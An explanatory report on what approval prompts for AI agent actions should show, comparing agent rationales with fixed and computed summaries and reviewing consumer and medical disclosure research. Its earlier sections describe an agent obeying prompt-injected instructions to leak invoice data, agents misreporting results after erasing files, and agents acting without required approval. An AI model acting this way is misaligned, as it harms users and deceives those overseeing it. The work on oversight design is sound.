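# Should people who approve AI actions rely on the model's own explanation?

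## What does a person see when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Some of these actions can do irreversible damage, so many agents stop before certain steps and ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse them. The request appears on a screen called the approval prompt, which often includes a line in which the agent describes the action or argues for it. Whether an approver should rely on that line depends partly on what else the prompt could show. Any text in the prompt is useful only if the approver understands it, still reads it after a hundred prompts, and isn't misled by it.

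### From the request to the click

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to track the history of their files. Each programmer has branches on their own machine, and the team shares another set on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

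The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its input. Here the tool is the command line and the input is a command. A separate program, the harness, runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then produces its next call. A session may go through hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). A person can step in at the harness, because it can check each call against a set of rules and show an approval prompt before running anything.

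Products differ in when the agent must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, must ask before it leaves its sandbox (the closed-off area in which it may work freely), uses the network, or runs commands outside a trusted set. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands, or reach the network. Deleting branches on a server requires the network, so either product would normally ask before running the command.

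But many such requests no longer reach a person. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor have started in "auto mode" by default since version 2.1.283. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The user still gets a prompt when one of their own rules requires it, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Codex has a similar option, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions using it stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Anthropic's classifier would block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The user could then open a list of blocked actions and approve it anyway.

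### Four kinds of information

Suppose the agent proposes this command:

```
git branch -r | grep 'origin/feature/' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete
```

That line is the **exact action**. The agent wrote it, but the harness will run it unchanged, so an approver who can read it knows what the computer will execute. The command lists the server's branches, selects those under "feature/", and deletes them from the server. It doesn't show how many branches match, what they are called, or whether anyone is still working on them. It also doesn't check how old the branches are, although the user asked about *old* branches. A programmer who reads shell commands fluently might notice that, but most other people would not.

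A **model-written rationale** for the same command might read:

> Deleting stale feature branches that are already merged, as you asked. Nothing is lost, because the work is in the main branch.

The agent wrote this sentence, which is by far the easiest of the four texts to read and the only one that gives a reason. But the agent selected branches by name alone, so it has no grounds for calling them "stale" or "already merged", and "as you asked" presents a vague request as specific permission. The same sentence might be entirely true in another repository, so the approver cannot tell whether it is accurate without checking it against something else. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost.

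A **fixed risk summary** comes from someone other than the agent, such as the vendor or the security team at the user's company, who writes it in advance for a whole type of action:

> Deleting a branch on the server removes it for everyone who uses the repository. Work that exists only on that branch may be lost.

Neither the agent nor an attacker who has slipped instructions into a file the agent reads can influence this text. But the text also leaves out the details of the request, so the approver sees the same two sentences whether the action affects one abandoned branch or forty live ones.

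A **consequence statement** describes what this particular action would do, and software builds it from recorded events without consulting the agent's account:

> This command would delete 14 branches from the shared server. Three of them hold commits that exist on no other branch. Two of your colleagues made those commits last week.

To produce it, a monitoring program would have to expand the pattern into a list of branch names and look up which saved changes ("commits") are unique to each branch. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval prompt of this kind. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, which the agent follows, copying the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv.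 It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. A statement above the buttons explains that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would now go to the auditor. The prompt does not label the transfer a violation, so the approver has to compare the statement with the restriction, and can open the recorded events that support the statement.

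A consequence statement can leave out whatever the monitor failed to record. Hossain and colleagues therefore give their monitor a separate verdict, "unknown", for actions whose history is incomplete, so that missing evidence is not mistaken for safety. This helps with gaps the monitor can detect, but if it misses a harmful effect altogether, the approver sees a reassuring, well-sourced statement that omits that effect. The statement also doesn't include the reason for the action, which an approver may legitimately want to know.

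### What current products display

Anthropic's documentation shows a Claude Code prompt for a routine command. The prompt has the heading "Bash command", followed by a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The line "This command requires approval" and a question about whether to proceed appear below. The user can answer yes, yes without being asked again about commands of this form, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no. The approver therefore sees the exact action and a very short description that the agent wrote as part of its tool call. The line about approval is fixed text and does not identify any risk.

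Anthropic withholds the same description when a classifier, rather than a person, reviews the action. In the design its engineers described, the harness removes the agent's prose and tool-call descriptions before the classifier judges an action, because the agent might produce "persuasive rationalizations" that lead the classifier to a bad decision. Claude Code also runs a Git status check before commands that would discard unsaved work, and passes the result to the classifier to give it a little information about the command's consequences.

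Before version 2.1.257, Claude Code users could press Ctrl+E on a shell prompt to get a model-generated explanation of the command, according to Anthropic's page on keyboard shortcuts. The option is gone as of that version, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) dates to the start of September 2026. In the forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for a similar feature, with a breakdown of each argument and a note on why the agent suggests the command, so they could stop approving "opaque one-liners".

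On 30 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the list of blocked actions so that users can no longer approve a call they cannot read in full, even if the only reason is that their terminal window is too short. The change ensures that users can see the whole command before approving it, but it does not help those who cannot understand the command.

Codex lets the agent write a justification for its request. A March 2026 code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026), sends Codex's automatic reviewer the actual reasons the sandbox or network blocked a command, but does not pass along the "agent-authored justification" as raw context for the retry. Codex also uses "justification" for the reason a user can store with a rule for a family of commands. The example in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026) is "Destructive Git operations need human review". A person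 wrote that sentence in advance, which makes it a rudimentary fixed risk summary. Anyone who reads a "justification" in Codex should check whether the agent or a person wrote it.

Agents that operate a web browser may show no approval prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, did not let them approve or deny its actions, and it went into Gmail without asking. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting. Anthropic's documentation does mention prompts for browser actions in Claude Code, so not all browser tools omit them.

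Michael and Roesner also found that an agent may act without a prompt even when its settings require approval. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. They also saw the commercial agents alternate between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that users can barely see or control. Researchers have mostly tried to avoid prompts. Only three of the 21 research proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they happen, while four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time.

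### Why the bare command is not enough

Even a careful approver may need the extra text in a prompt, because the command alone can be too hard to interpret. The best evidence for this comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Some reports describe confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and leaked passwords, while others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. They counted the user's review among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, including some of the same reports, a prompt appeared, but the user could not work out from the command it showed how their files would be affected.

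Sometimes the command is too long to follow. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing one word in a file. The proposed script first checks that the file exists and prints an error if it does not, then makes the replacement, then searches the file for both the old word and the new one. An approver who sees scripts like this all day has to decipher a lot of code to learn that each one changes very little.

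Short commands can be worse, because their effects may depend on code that the prompt doesn't show. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Building a project can run a script hidden in a component that someone else wrote, and that script can read the user's private login keys. The user couldn't discover this by reading the command, however carefully. In other cases the danger is visible, but only to an expert. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that directory.

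These reports are public complaints, and people don't complain about prompts that worked, so the reports cannot show how often a command shown without an explanation misleads people. They do show that it happens, and in several ways. They also give a reason to doubt that the agent's own description would help. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in one it said there had been no problems right after it erased a file. An agent that cannot tell what a command did is unlikely to have described the effect correctly beforehand.

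The invoice example is a harder case because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. An expert could understand the request to send report.csv perfectly and still be unable to tell that the file contains forbidden data, because the agent put the data there several steps earlier. The branch deletion is somewhat similar. It is wrong because the command doesn't match what the user meant by "old branches".

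### Measuring good approval

Hossain and colleagues compare prompts using two measures of how well people decide with them. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that approvers allow, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted proposals that they allow. A good prompt keeps the unsafe rate low and the legitimate rate high.

The unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate are each easy to game alone. Each participant in the experiment judged twelve proposals, six harmful and six harmless. A participant who refused all twelve would have a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0%, but also a legitimate approval rate of 0%, which makes the agent useless. One who approved all twelve would score 100% on both. Overall accuracy would not distinguish these two participants, because each would have decided half the cases correctly. Accuracy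 is an even poorer guide outside the laboratory, where harmful proposals are presumably much rarer. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, a person who approves everything without looking is right 99 times out of 100.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. If seven of every hundred proposals were harmful, users could reach that figure by refusing exactly those seven, for an unsafe approval rate of 0% and a legitimate approval rate of 100%. They could also reach it by approving all seven and refusing seven harmless ones, for an unsafe approval rate of 100% and a legitimate approval rate of about 92%. A warning that merely frightens people lowers both rates, but it would look like a success in a study that reported only unsafe approvals.

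Calculating either rate requires knowing which proposals are harmful. In an experiment, the researchers decide that in advance. In the branch case, whether a proposal is harmful depends on what the user intended. A user who is also the approver knows this better than the agent does, but lacks a reliable account of what the command would delete.

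## Do short summaries help consumers decide?

Governments have relied on short texts like the fixed risk summary for decades. In many countries, a lender must state the cost of a loan before the borrower signs, and an investment fund must describe its fees and risks to investors. These texts are disclosures, meaning information that one party gives another, by law or by choice, before the other decides. Researchers have tested disclosures on shoppers, borrowers and investors, and their results give some idea of whether a short summary could help an approver.

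For a disclosure to work, a person has to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it. If nine people in ten pass each step, only about two-thirds pass all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Few studies cover more than one or two steps. Researchers can hand people a form and quiz them to learn whether it is clear, but this doesn't show whether anyone would read it at home. When researchers instead mail out a letter and check bank records afterwards, they learn whether behaviour changed, but if it didn't, they can't easily tell why.

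People can use a disclosure without changing their decision. A borrower who understands what a loan costs and takes it anyway may have used the information well, and an approver may read an accurate warning and rightly approve the action. A change in behaviour is therefore only a rough sign that a disclosure helped.

### Noticing and reading

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. This result weakens the theory in law and economics that a minority of careful buyers keeps sellers honest for everyone else. Someone approving an AI's action couldn't rely on such a minority anyway, because usually nobody else is looking at the command.

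Other estimates are higher, but still low. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran experiments on online terms for the UK government, puts the published range at under 1% to roughly 20% of people opening terms or privacy policies. Expertise doesn't seem to make people much more likely to read them. The literature review in the team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in the UK, the US and the EU. Fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

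In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used the browsing records of software shoppers and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. The records can't show whether these readers misunderstood the terms or understood them and didn't care.

Unlike a licence link, an approval prompt stops the agent and puts its text in front of the approver. Approvers will therefore notice the text, at least for the first few prompts, but the prompt doesn't make them read it. A vendor also can't find out whether they read it by asking them. In *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) surveyed indebted credit card holders in Mexico, and 92% said they read their monthly statement carefully. Yet only 3% claimed to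 know their exact interest rate, and another 34% claimed to know it to within five percentage points.

### Understanding

A better form can make a large difference to people who do read it. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested two sets of mortgage forms for the US Federal Trade Commission. They first interviewed 36 recent borrowers, many of whom had misread the forms that US law then required. *Improving Mortgage Disclosures* (2008), Lacko and Pappalardo's later presentation of the work, reports that many borrowers thought a "discount fee" was a discount they had received, when it was a fee they had paid. Many also thought the "amount financed" was the size of their loan, although that figure leaves out prepaid finance charges.

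Lacko and Pappalardo then wrote their own form. They ignored the existing rules, asked which costs a borrower most needs to know, and put those on the first of three pages in plain language. In late 2005, 819 people who had recently taken out mortgages examined the paperwork for two hypothetical loans. Half the people received the existing forms and half received the new one. Those with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, while those with the new form answered 80% correctly. The gain was 22 percentage points for a complicated loan and 16 for a simple one. Borrowers with weaker credit gained about as much as the rest.

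The largest improvement came from adding up the up-front charges for the reader. With the existing forms, 87% of people could not identify the total. The new form printed it, and the share fell to 22%. The new form also highlighted the balloon payment, a large lump sum due at the end of some loans, but 30% of readers missed it, the same share as with the old forms. If three in ten people can overlook a highlighted lump sum on a page they have been told to study, a vendor shouldn't assume that an approver will take in a risk just because the prompt states it.

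Participants could look at the forms while they answered, and none had to choose a real loan. The 80% therefore measures only understanding, under easier conditions than in a lender's office. The interviews give a better idea of what happens there. Many borrowers had not understood the disclosures and had relied on the loan officer to explain them. An approver who can't read a shell command is in much the same position, with the agent's explanation in place of the loan officer's.

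Lacko and Pappalardo also warn that forms that make sense to "well-intentioned bureaucrats often bewilder consumers", and they want regulators to test every new form on the public first. Researchers are still working on how to do that cheaply. Spurlino (2024) presented an experimental "wind tunnel" for measuring how complex a disclosure format is, and applied it first to privacy policies.

### Acting

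The clearest failure of short summaries involves mutual funds, which pool investors' money and charge fees for managing it. Their legal prospectuses can run to hundreds of pages, but since 2009 US funds have been allowed to send investors a Summary Prospectus of two to four pages instead. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested a version of this summary on 186 administrative and technical staff at Harvard. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds, and received 0.1% of the later value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. One group of 62 had the full prospectuses, a second had only the summaries, and a third had the summaries and could ask for the full documents, which very few did.

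People who received the summaries spent 22.5 minutes on their choices, compared with 31.2 minutes for those with the full documents. But they chose funds with similar fees and past returns, and they were no more confident in their choices. The groups were too small to reliably detect a fee reduction of a few tenths of a percentage point.

The summary also failed to correct a much larger mistake. Half the participants knew that the experimenters would cash in their portfolios after one month. Many of the funds charged a "load", a one-off fee for buying or selling, which makes little sense to pay on such a short investment. These participants nevertheless paid loads that averaged 3% of their money, two percentage points more than they needed to. To earn back the extra 2% in a month, a fund would have to outgrow a no-load fund by a factor of 1/0.98. Nobody could reasonably expect that pace,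 which would put the fund 27% ahead after a year, since (1/0.98)¹² ≈ 1.27. The summary listed the loads, but participants who had it made the mistake as readily as those who did not. Beshears and colleagues conclude that the participants either did not understand loads or did not take them into account.

Simpler privacy notices fared no better. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the layouts that lawmakers and interest groups recommend as best practice. They also tested warning boxes about the least expected ways a firm will use people's data, which are similar to the fixed risk summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), a law firm's notice of the study, quotes their conclusion that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior". According to the University of Chicago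 Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, and the two expected readers to distrust a result that supported his views, so they circulated their paper to colleagues before collecting any data.

The Mexican trial is by far the largest of these experiments. Seira and colleagues worked with a bank and the national banking regulator, and selected 167,190 credit cards from the riskiest third of the bank's clients. The bank mailed one of seven messages to 77,175 of these clients and nothing extra to the others. One message gave the client's own interest rate, which averaged 44% a year, in very large type. In the following month, recipients owed 35 pesos less than the control group, on an average debt of about 17,400 pesos. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out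 a fall of much more than 1%.

Other messages had small effects. Some clients saw a drawing of a thermometer showing that they were at higher risk of default than similar people, and the share behind on their payments fell by 1.5 percentage points, from about 18%. A warning that people tend to overestimate how fast they will pay off their debts reduced average debt by 0.7%. These effects faded within a month or two. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Are Information Disclosures Effective in the Credit Card Market?* that the effects also varied with income, with the high-risk message reducing late payment mainly among poorer clients.

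Two of the messages backfired. One told clients how many months they would need to clear their debt if they made only the minimum payments. The average was 27 months, while clients in a later survey guessed 13. The message didn't reduce debt, and among clients who already owed a lot or regularly paid interest, more fell behind on payments. Seira and colleagues suggest that some may have given up when they learned how long repayment would take. The other message, which the bank added, congratulated clients whose risk was low for their group. Although it was accurate, it raised late payment by 1.4 percentage points. An approver who reads that an action is low-risk could relax in the same way, even if the text is true.

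All these figures measure the effect of sending a message, since nobody knows how many clients read theirs. But the envelopes looked identical from the outside, and some of the messages changed behaviour, so many clients must have opened them. The interest-rate message probably failed after clients opened it, and one reason may be that some had nowhere else to borrow. Among some 7,500 clients who also held another bank's card, and so could borrow elsewhere, the message cut debt on the first card by 525 pesos, or about 3%. However, this is only one of several subgroups that Seira and colleagues examined, and the effect was weaker a month later.

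Borrowers responded more strongly to a message about payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, worked with a large US lender that hands over its cash in an envelope. For two weeks, staff at 77 stores in eleven states used envelopes with different printing on different days. One of them compared the cost in dollars of owing $300 to a payday lender and on a credit card:

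| Source of the $300 | Cost for two weeks | Cost for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Payday loan | $45 | $270 |
| Credit card | $2.50 | $15 |

Over the next four months, customers who received this envelope were 5.9 percentage points (11%) less likely to borrow again in a given pay period than customers who received the ordinary envelope. They also borrowed $55 (23%) less per pay period. A second envelope, which compared the annual interest rate on the payday loan (443%) with the rate on a credit card (16%), reduced borrowing by $38 per pay period. The law already required the store to disclose the annual rate, but many customers believed it was 15%, apparently because the fee was about $15 per $100 borrowed.

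The trial measured real borrowing, so the dollar message must have got some people through all four steps. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on a blog about credit and bankruptcy, points out that only people who borrowed a small part of their income responded. Those with larger loans may not have responded because they were already trapped. In the trial's public registration, Bertrand and Morse (2017) say they are agnostic about whether disclosure is enough to remedy payday borrowing, but note that it costs very little.

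Some historical evidence supports stating the cost of credit in dollars. Zaki (2019) compiled credit terms from twentieth-century mail-order catalogues and found that prices jumped in the 1960s, when sellers switched from stating this cost in dollars to stating an interest rate, though much else changed in that decade. But she also ran an experiment, in which people who saw only an interest rate couldn't work out what they would owe and so made worse decisions about borrowing and buying.

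### Restaurant grades and the missing 20%

For years the favourite example of a disclosure that works was the letter grade for hygiene in restaurant windows. Los Angeles County introduced these grades in 1998. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted grades.

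Later research has cast doubt on whether the grades caused the fall in admissions. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles would therefore have fallen as the outbreak passed, with or without the grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

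In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the fall is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with its Southern Californian neighbours. That comparison is more informative because those neighbours went through the same outbreak. Grades may still affect health, since Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

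Later work suggests that customers do respond to inspection scores, a question Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to get a second.

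A restaurant's grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Customers can't detect either problem from the grade in the window.

### The argument for giving up on disclosure

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should largely stop relying on disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must present it well, and people must read and use it, although most people would rather not study every decision they face. Shorter texts don't solve this, because shortening the description of a complicated choice doesn't make the choice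 simpler. Disclosures also accumulate, so even if each summary is good and easy to read, a person couldn't read all the ones they meet in a year. In testimony to the US Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that simplification had failed for decades and advised members who worry about data collection to look for remedies other than disclosure.

Richard Craswell, another law professor, objected to how they judged disclosure. He distinguished "static" disclosures, which help people choose among the products on offer, from "dynamic" ones, which push sellers to improve their products. A dynamic disclosure can succeed even if most customers ignore it, as with the San Francisco restaurants that cleaned up after an alert. A disclosure that costs little and does some good can also be worth having even if people don't fully understand it. Ryan Bubb gave his verdict in the title of his 2015 review of the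 book, *TMI? Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD*. He treated the Los Angeles study as a landmark but, as Ho and colleagues note, he also asked why grades seemed to have reduced illness so much more there than elsewhere. The salmonella outbreak seems to explain much of the difference, which leaves defenders of disclosure without their best case.

The Australian and Dutch financial regulators take a position between these camps. In ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), they collect case studies from their own markets and elsewhere, and conclude that disclosure is necessary but often not sufficient. Firms can distract customers from a disclosure or make their products so complicated that no summary helps, and some disclosures increase people's trust in advisers who have a conflict of interest. The regulators caution that each case is specific to its product. Like Craswell,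 they see value in disclosures that consumers don't read, because journalists, competitors and regulators read them.

That defence is of little use for approval prompts. Journalists and competitors don't read a prompt about fourteen branches on one company's server, so the text can help only by informing the approver. The point about accumulation applies more strongly to approval prompts than to mortgages, because most people take out a mortgage a few times in their lives, while an approver may see dozens of prompts in a day.

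### Why some summaries work

The successful disclosures gave people a figure they could use without further work. The payday envelope showed the total fees over three months next to the cost of a credit card. The mortgage form printed totals, and a hygiene grade is a single letter. The Summary Prospectus was short, but it listed purchase fees, exit fees and annual expenses separately. This left the hardest part to investors, who had to combine the fees for their own holding period and then do the same for three other funds. ASIC and AFM cite experiments in which people became very bad at telling good deals from bad ones once they had to weigh more than two or three features, and education helped only slightly.

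A single figure can also mislead. The same authorities describe Australians who chose home insurance by price because it was the only thing they could easily compare, and who never learned that the policies covered different things. A risk score on an approval prompt could mislead people in the same way if, for example, it measured how many files an action affected but not whether they were backed up.

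Timing also seems to matter, though the evidence is thinner. Customers see a hygiene grade at the door. The payday envelope came too late to affect the loan inside it, but the due date was written on the outside, so borrowers probably had it at hand when they next had to decide whether to repay or renew. The Mexican letters arrived when most recipients had no particular decision to make. Yet good timing isn't enough, since Harvard staff had the fund summaries in front of them while they chose.

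To act on a summary, people also need an alternative. A diner can walk to the next restaurant, and the Mexican clients who responded to their interest rate had another card. The payday borrowers who ignored the envelope were those with the largest loans relative to their income, who probably had the fewest alternatives. No experiment has varied the figure, the timing and the alternative separately, so this account rests on comparisons between trials that differ in many other ways.

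An approval prompt appears when the approver has to decide, and a consequence statement can give the relevant figures, such as fourteen branches to be deleted, three with work that exists nowhere else. Giving the approver a good alternative is harder. If the only other button is a refusal that stops the job, an approver who understands the risk may still click "yes", much as the most indebted borrowers kept borrowing. For the branch deletion, the prompt could offer a better option, which is to delete only the eleven branches whose work also exists elsewhere.

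## Do consent forms and drug summaries inform patients?

Doctors must try to make sure that patients understand what they are told, whereas consumer law usually requires a lender only to give the borrower a form. Patients can always refuse a treatment or a clinical trial, and informed consent means that they agree to it voluntarily after learning what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) say that the American requirement for patients to understand what they hear dates from a 1957 court case. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, doctors should explain risks and benefits in language that a middle-school pupil could follow, describe other options and invite questions.

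A signature is worth little without understanding, so medical researchers have spent decades testing what patients actually knew when they signed.

### Testing what patients understood

Researchers usually test patients' understanding with a questionnaire. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that gave questionnaires to people in clinical trials or to the parents of children in them. It excluded studies that only asked people whether they felt well informed, since people can overestimate what they know. In an Argentine study it included, 51% of 105 rheumatology patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on the test.

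Patients in many trials need to understand randomisation, which means that chance, and not the doctor, decides which treatment each person gets. They may also need to know that some people will receive a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. The share who answered correctly varied enormously between studies:

| What patients should know | Lowest share correct | Highest share correct |
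|---|---|---|
| They are free to leave the trial | 63% (arthritis patients, US) | 100% (multiple sclerosis patients, Italy) |
| Chance decides who gets which treatment | 10% (rheumatology patients, Argentina) | 96% (people screened for an HIV vaccine trial, US) |
| Some people get a placebo | 13% (eye patients, Canada) | 87% (arthritis patients, US) |
| Risks or side effects | 7% (malaria vaccine trial, Mali) | 100% (multiple sclerosis patients, Italy) |

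Some of this variation comes from the tests. Most relied on memory, but some patients answered within an hour of the consent discussion and others up to five years later. The Italian patients could look up the answers in the form, but only about 35% of those who hadn't found the right passage answered correctly about the trial's benefits, compared with about 97% of those who had. The type of question also matters, because ticking the right box is easier than naming a risk from memory. The meta-analysis *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* counts being able to name a risk as part of understanding.

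Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, but their table doesn't support this. The conclusion holds for the Argentine patients and some in the Canadian study, but in the other six studies that asked about randomisation, about half the patients or more answered correctly. The wide range of results is the more reliable finding, and it means a signature alone is weak evidence of what the signer understood.

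Patients may also know their rights much better than their risks. Among 50 American cancer patients in the review, 90% knew that they could leave the trial, but only 20% understood that taking part carried additional risks. Over 30% did not know that other treatments were available. An approver could similarly know that they can reject an AI's action without understanding what the action would do.

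Extra time to read doesn't necessarily help. *Informed Consent in Clinical Studies Involving Human Participants* reports interviews with clinicians in Germany, who said that patients often have 24 hours or more between receiving the information and signing but rarely study the papers at home in that time.

### Cutting two-thirds of the words

Consent forms have become longer and harder to read, so an obvious remedy is to shorten them. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested this within START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin drug treatment immediately or wait. The standard consent form was 5,927 words long. Grady and colleagues wrote a 1,821-word version with simpler sentences, less repetition, and more tables and bullet points. They randomly assigned 77 clinics to each form, and 4,229 patients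 in 21 countries completed a questionnaire after signing.

The most important question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. The possible answers included what each patient wanted, what the researchers thought was best for each patient, and the correct answer, "a random method like flipping a coin". The correct answer was chosen by 82.0% of patients given the standard form and 80.2% of those given the concise form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form scored 0.8 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −3.7 to +5.2). This rules out a large effect in either direction. The median score on the full 16-question test was 13 in both groups. The only clear improvement with the concise form was that fewer people complained about the length, 11% compared with 19%.

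With either form, nearly one patient in five joined the trial without understanding that chance would decide their treatment.

The forms may have mattered little because clinics also talked patients through the trial. About half the clinics usually spent an hour or more doing this, which could have made up for whatever a form failed to convey. The concise form was also only slightly easier to read, at grade 9.2 rather than 10.3, and sponsors and review committees worried about leaving things out. Most importantly, the two forms contained much the same information. Lacko and Pappalardo's mortgage form, which did improve understanding, also added up the charges for the reader.

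Understanding differed more between groups of patients than between forms. Of patients without a high school diploma, 73% understood randomisation, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. At clinics that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% of patients understood it, compared with 78% at the others. The mailing may not have caused this difference, because the clinics chose whether to mail the form, and those that did may also have explained the trial better.

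START suggests that vendors are unlikely to improve an approval prompt much just by shortening it. But the result is also reassuring, because cutting some 4,000 words from the consent form did no measurable harm.

### Adding the missing numbers

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, researchers at Dartmouth's medical school, were more concerned about what drug information leaves out. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) uses the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that people with depression can take alongside an antidepressant that isn't working well enough. Neither the magazine advertisement nor the official pharmacy leaflet gave any figures on how well the drug works. Both listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, alongside milder problems such as headache and nausea.

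Their alternative, the Drug Facts Box, is a single page built around a table of how often each outcome occurred with and without the drug. The figures come mainly from the trial data that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, examines before approving a drug. In the Abilify trials, compared with placebo, an additional 11% of patients had a clinically important improvement and an additional 21% developed akathisia. A patient can weigh these two numbers against each other, which isn't possible with a bare list of side effects.

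Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested the Drug Facts Box in a randomised trial with 231 people. Everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was objectively better, but only some people's advertisements included the box. According to the magazine Dartmouth Medicine, 70% of the people who saw the box identified the better drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of those who saw standard advertisements. The effect on choices was smaller, with 68% of the box group choosing the better drug, compared with 31% of the control group. The control group did better on choices than on knowledge because people can pick the right drug by luck or for the wrong reason.

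In a second trial, on drugs for preventing heart disease, 72% of participants with the box correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are far larger than any in START, probably because the control groups were different. START patients all received similar information, in more or fewer words. In the drug trials, the control group saw standard advertisements, which seldom contain any figures on benefit, so many people had no way to find the right answer. The trials therefore show that people can use good numbers when they have them, but not that a box is the best way to present them.

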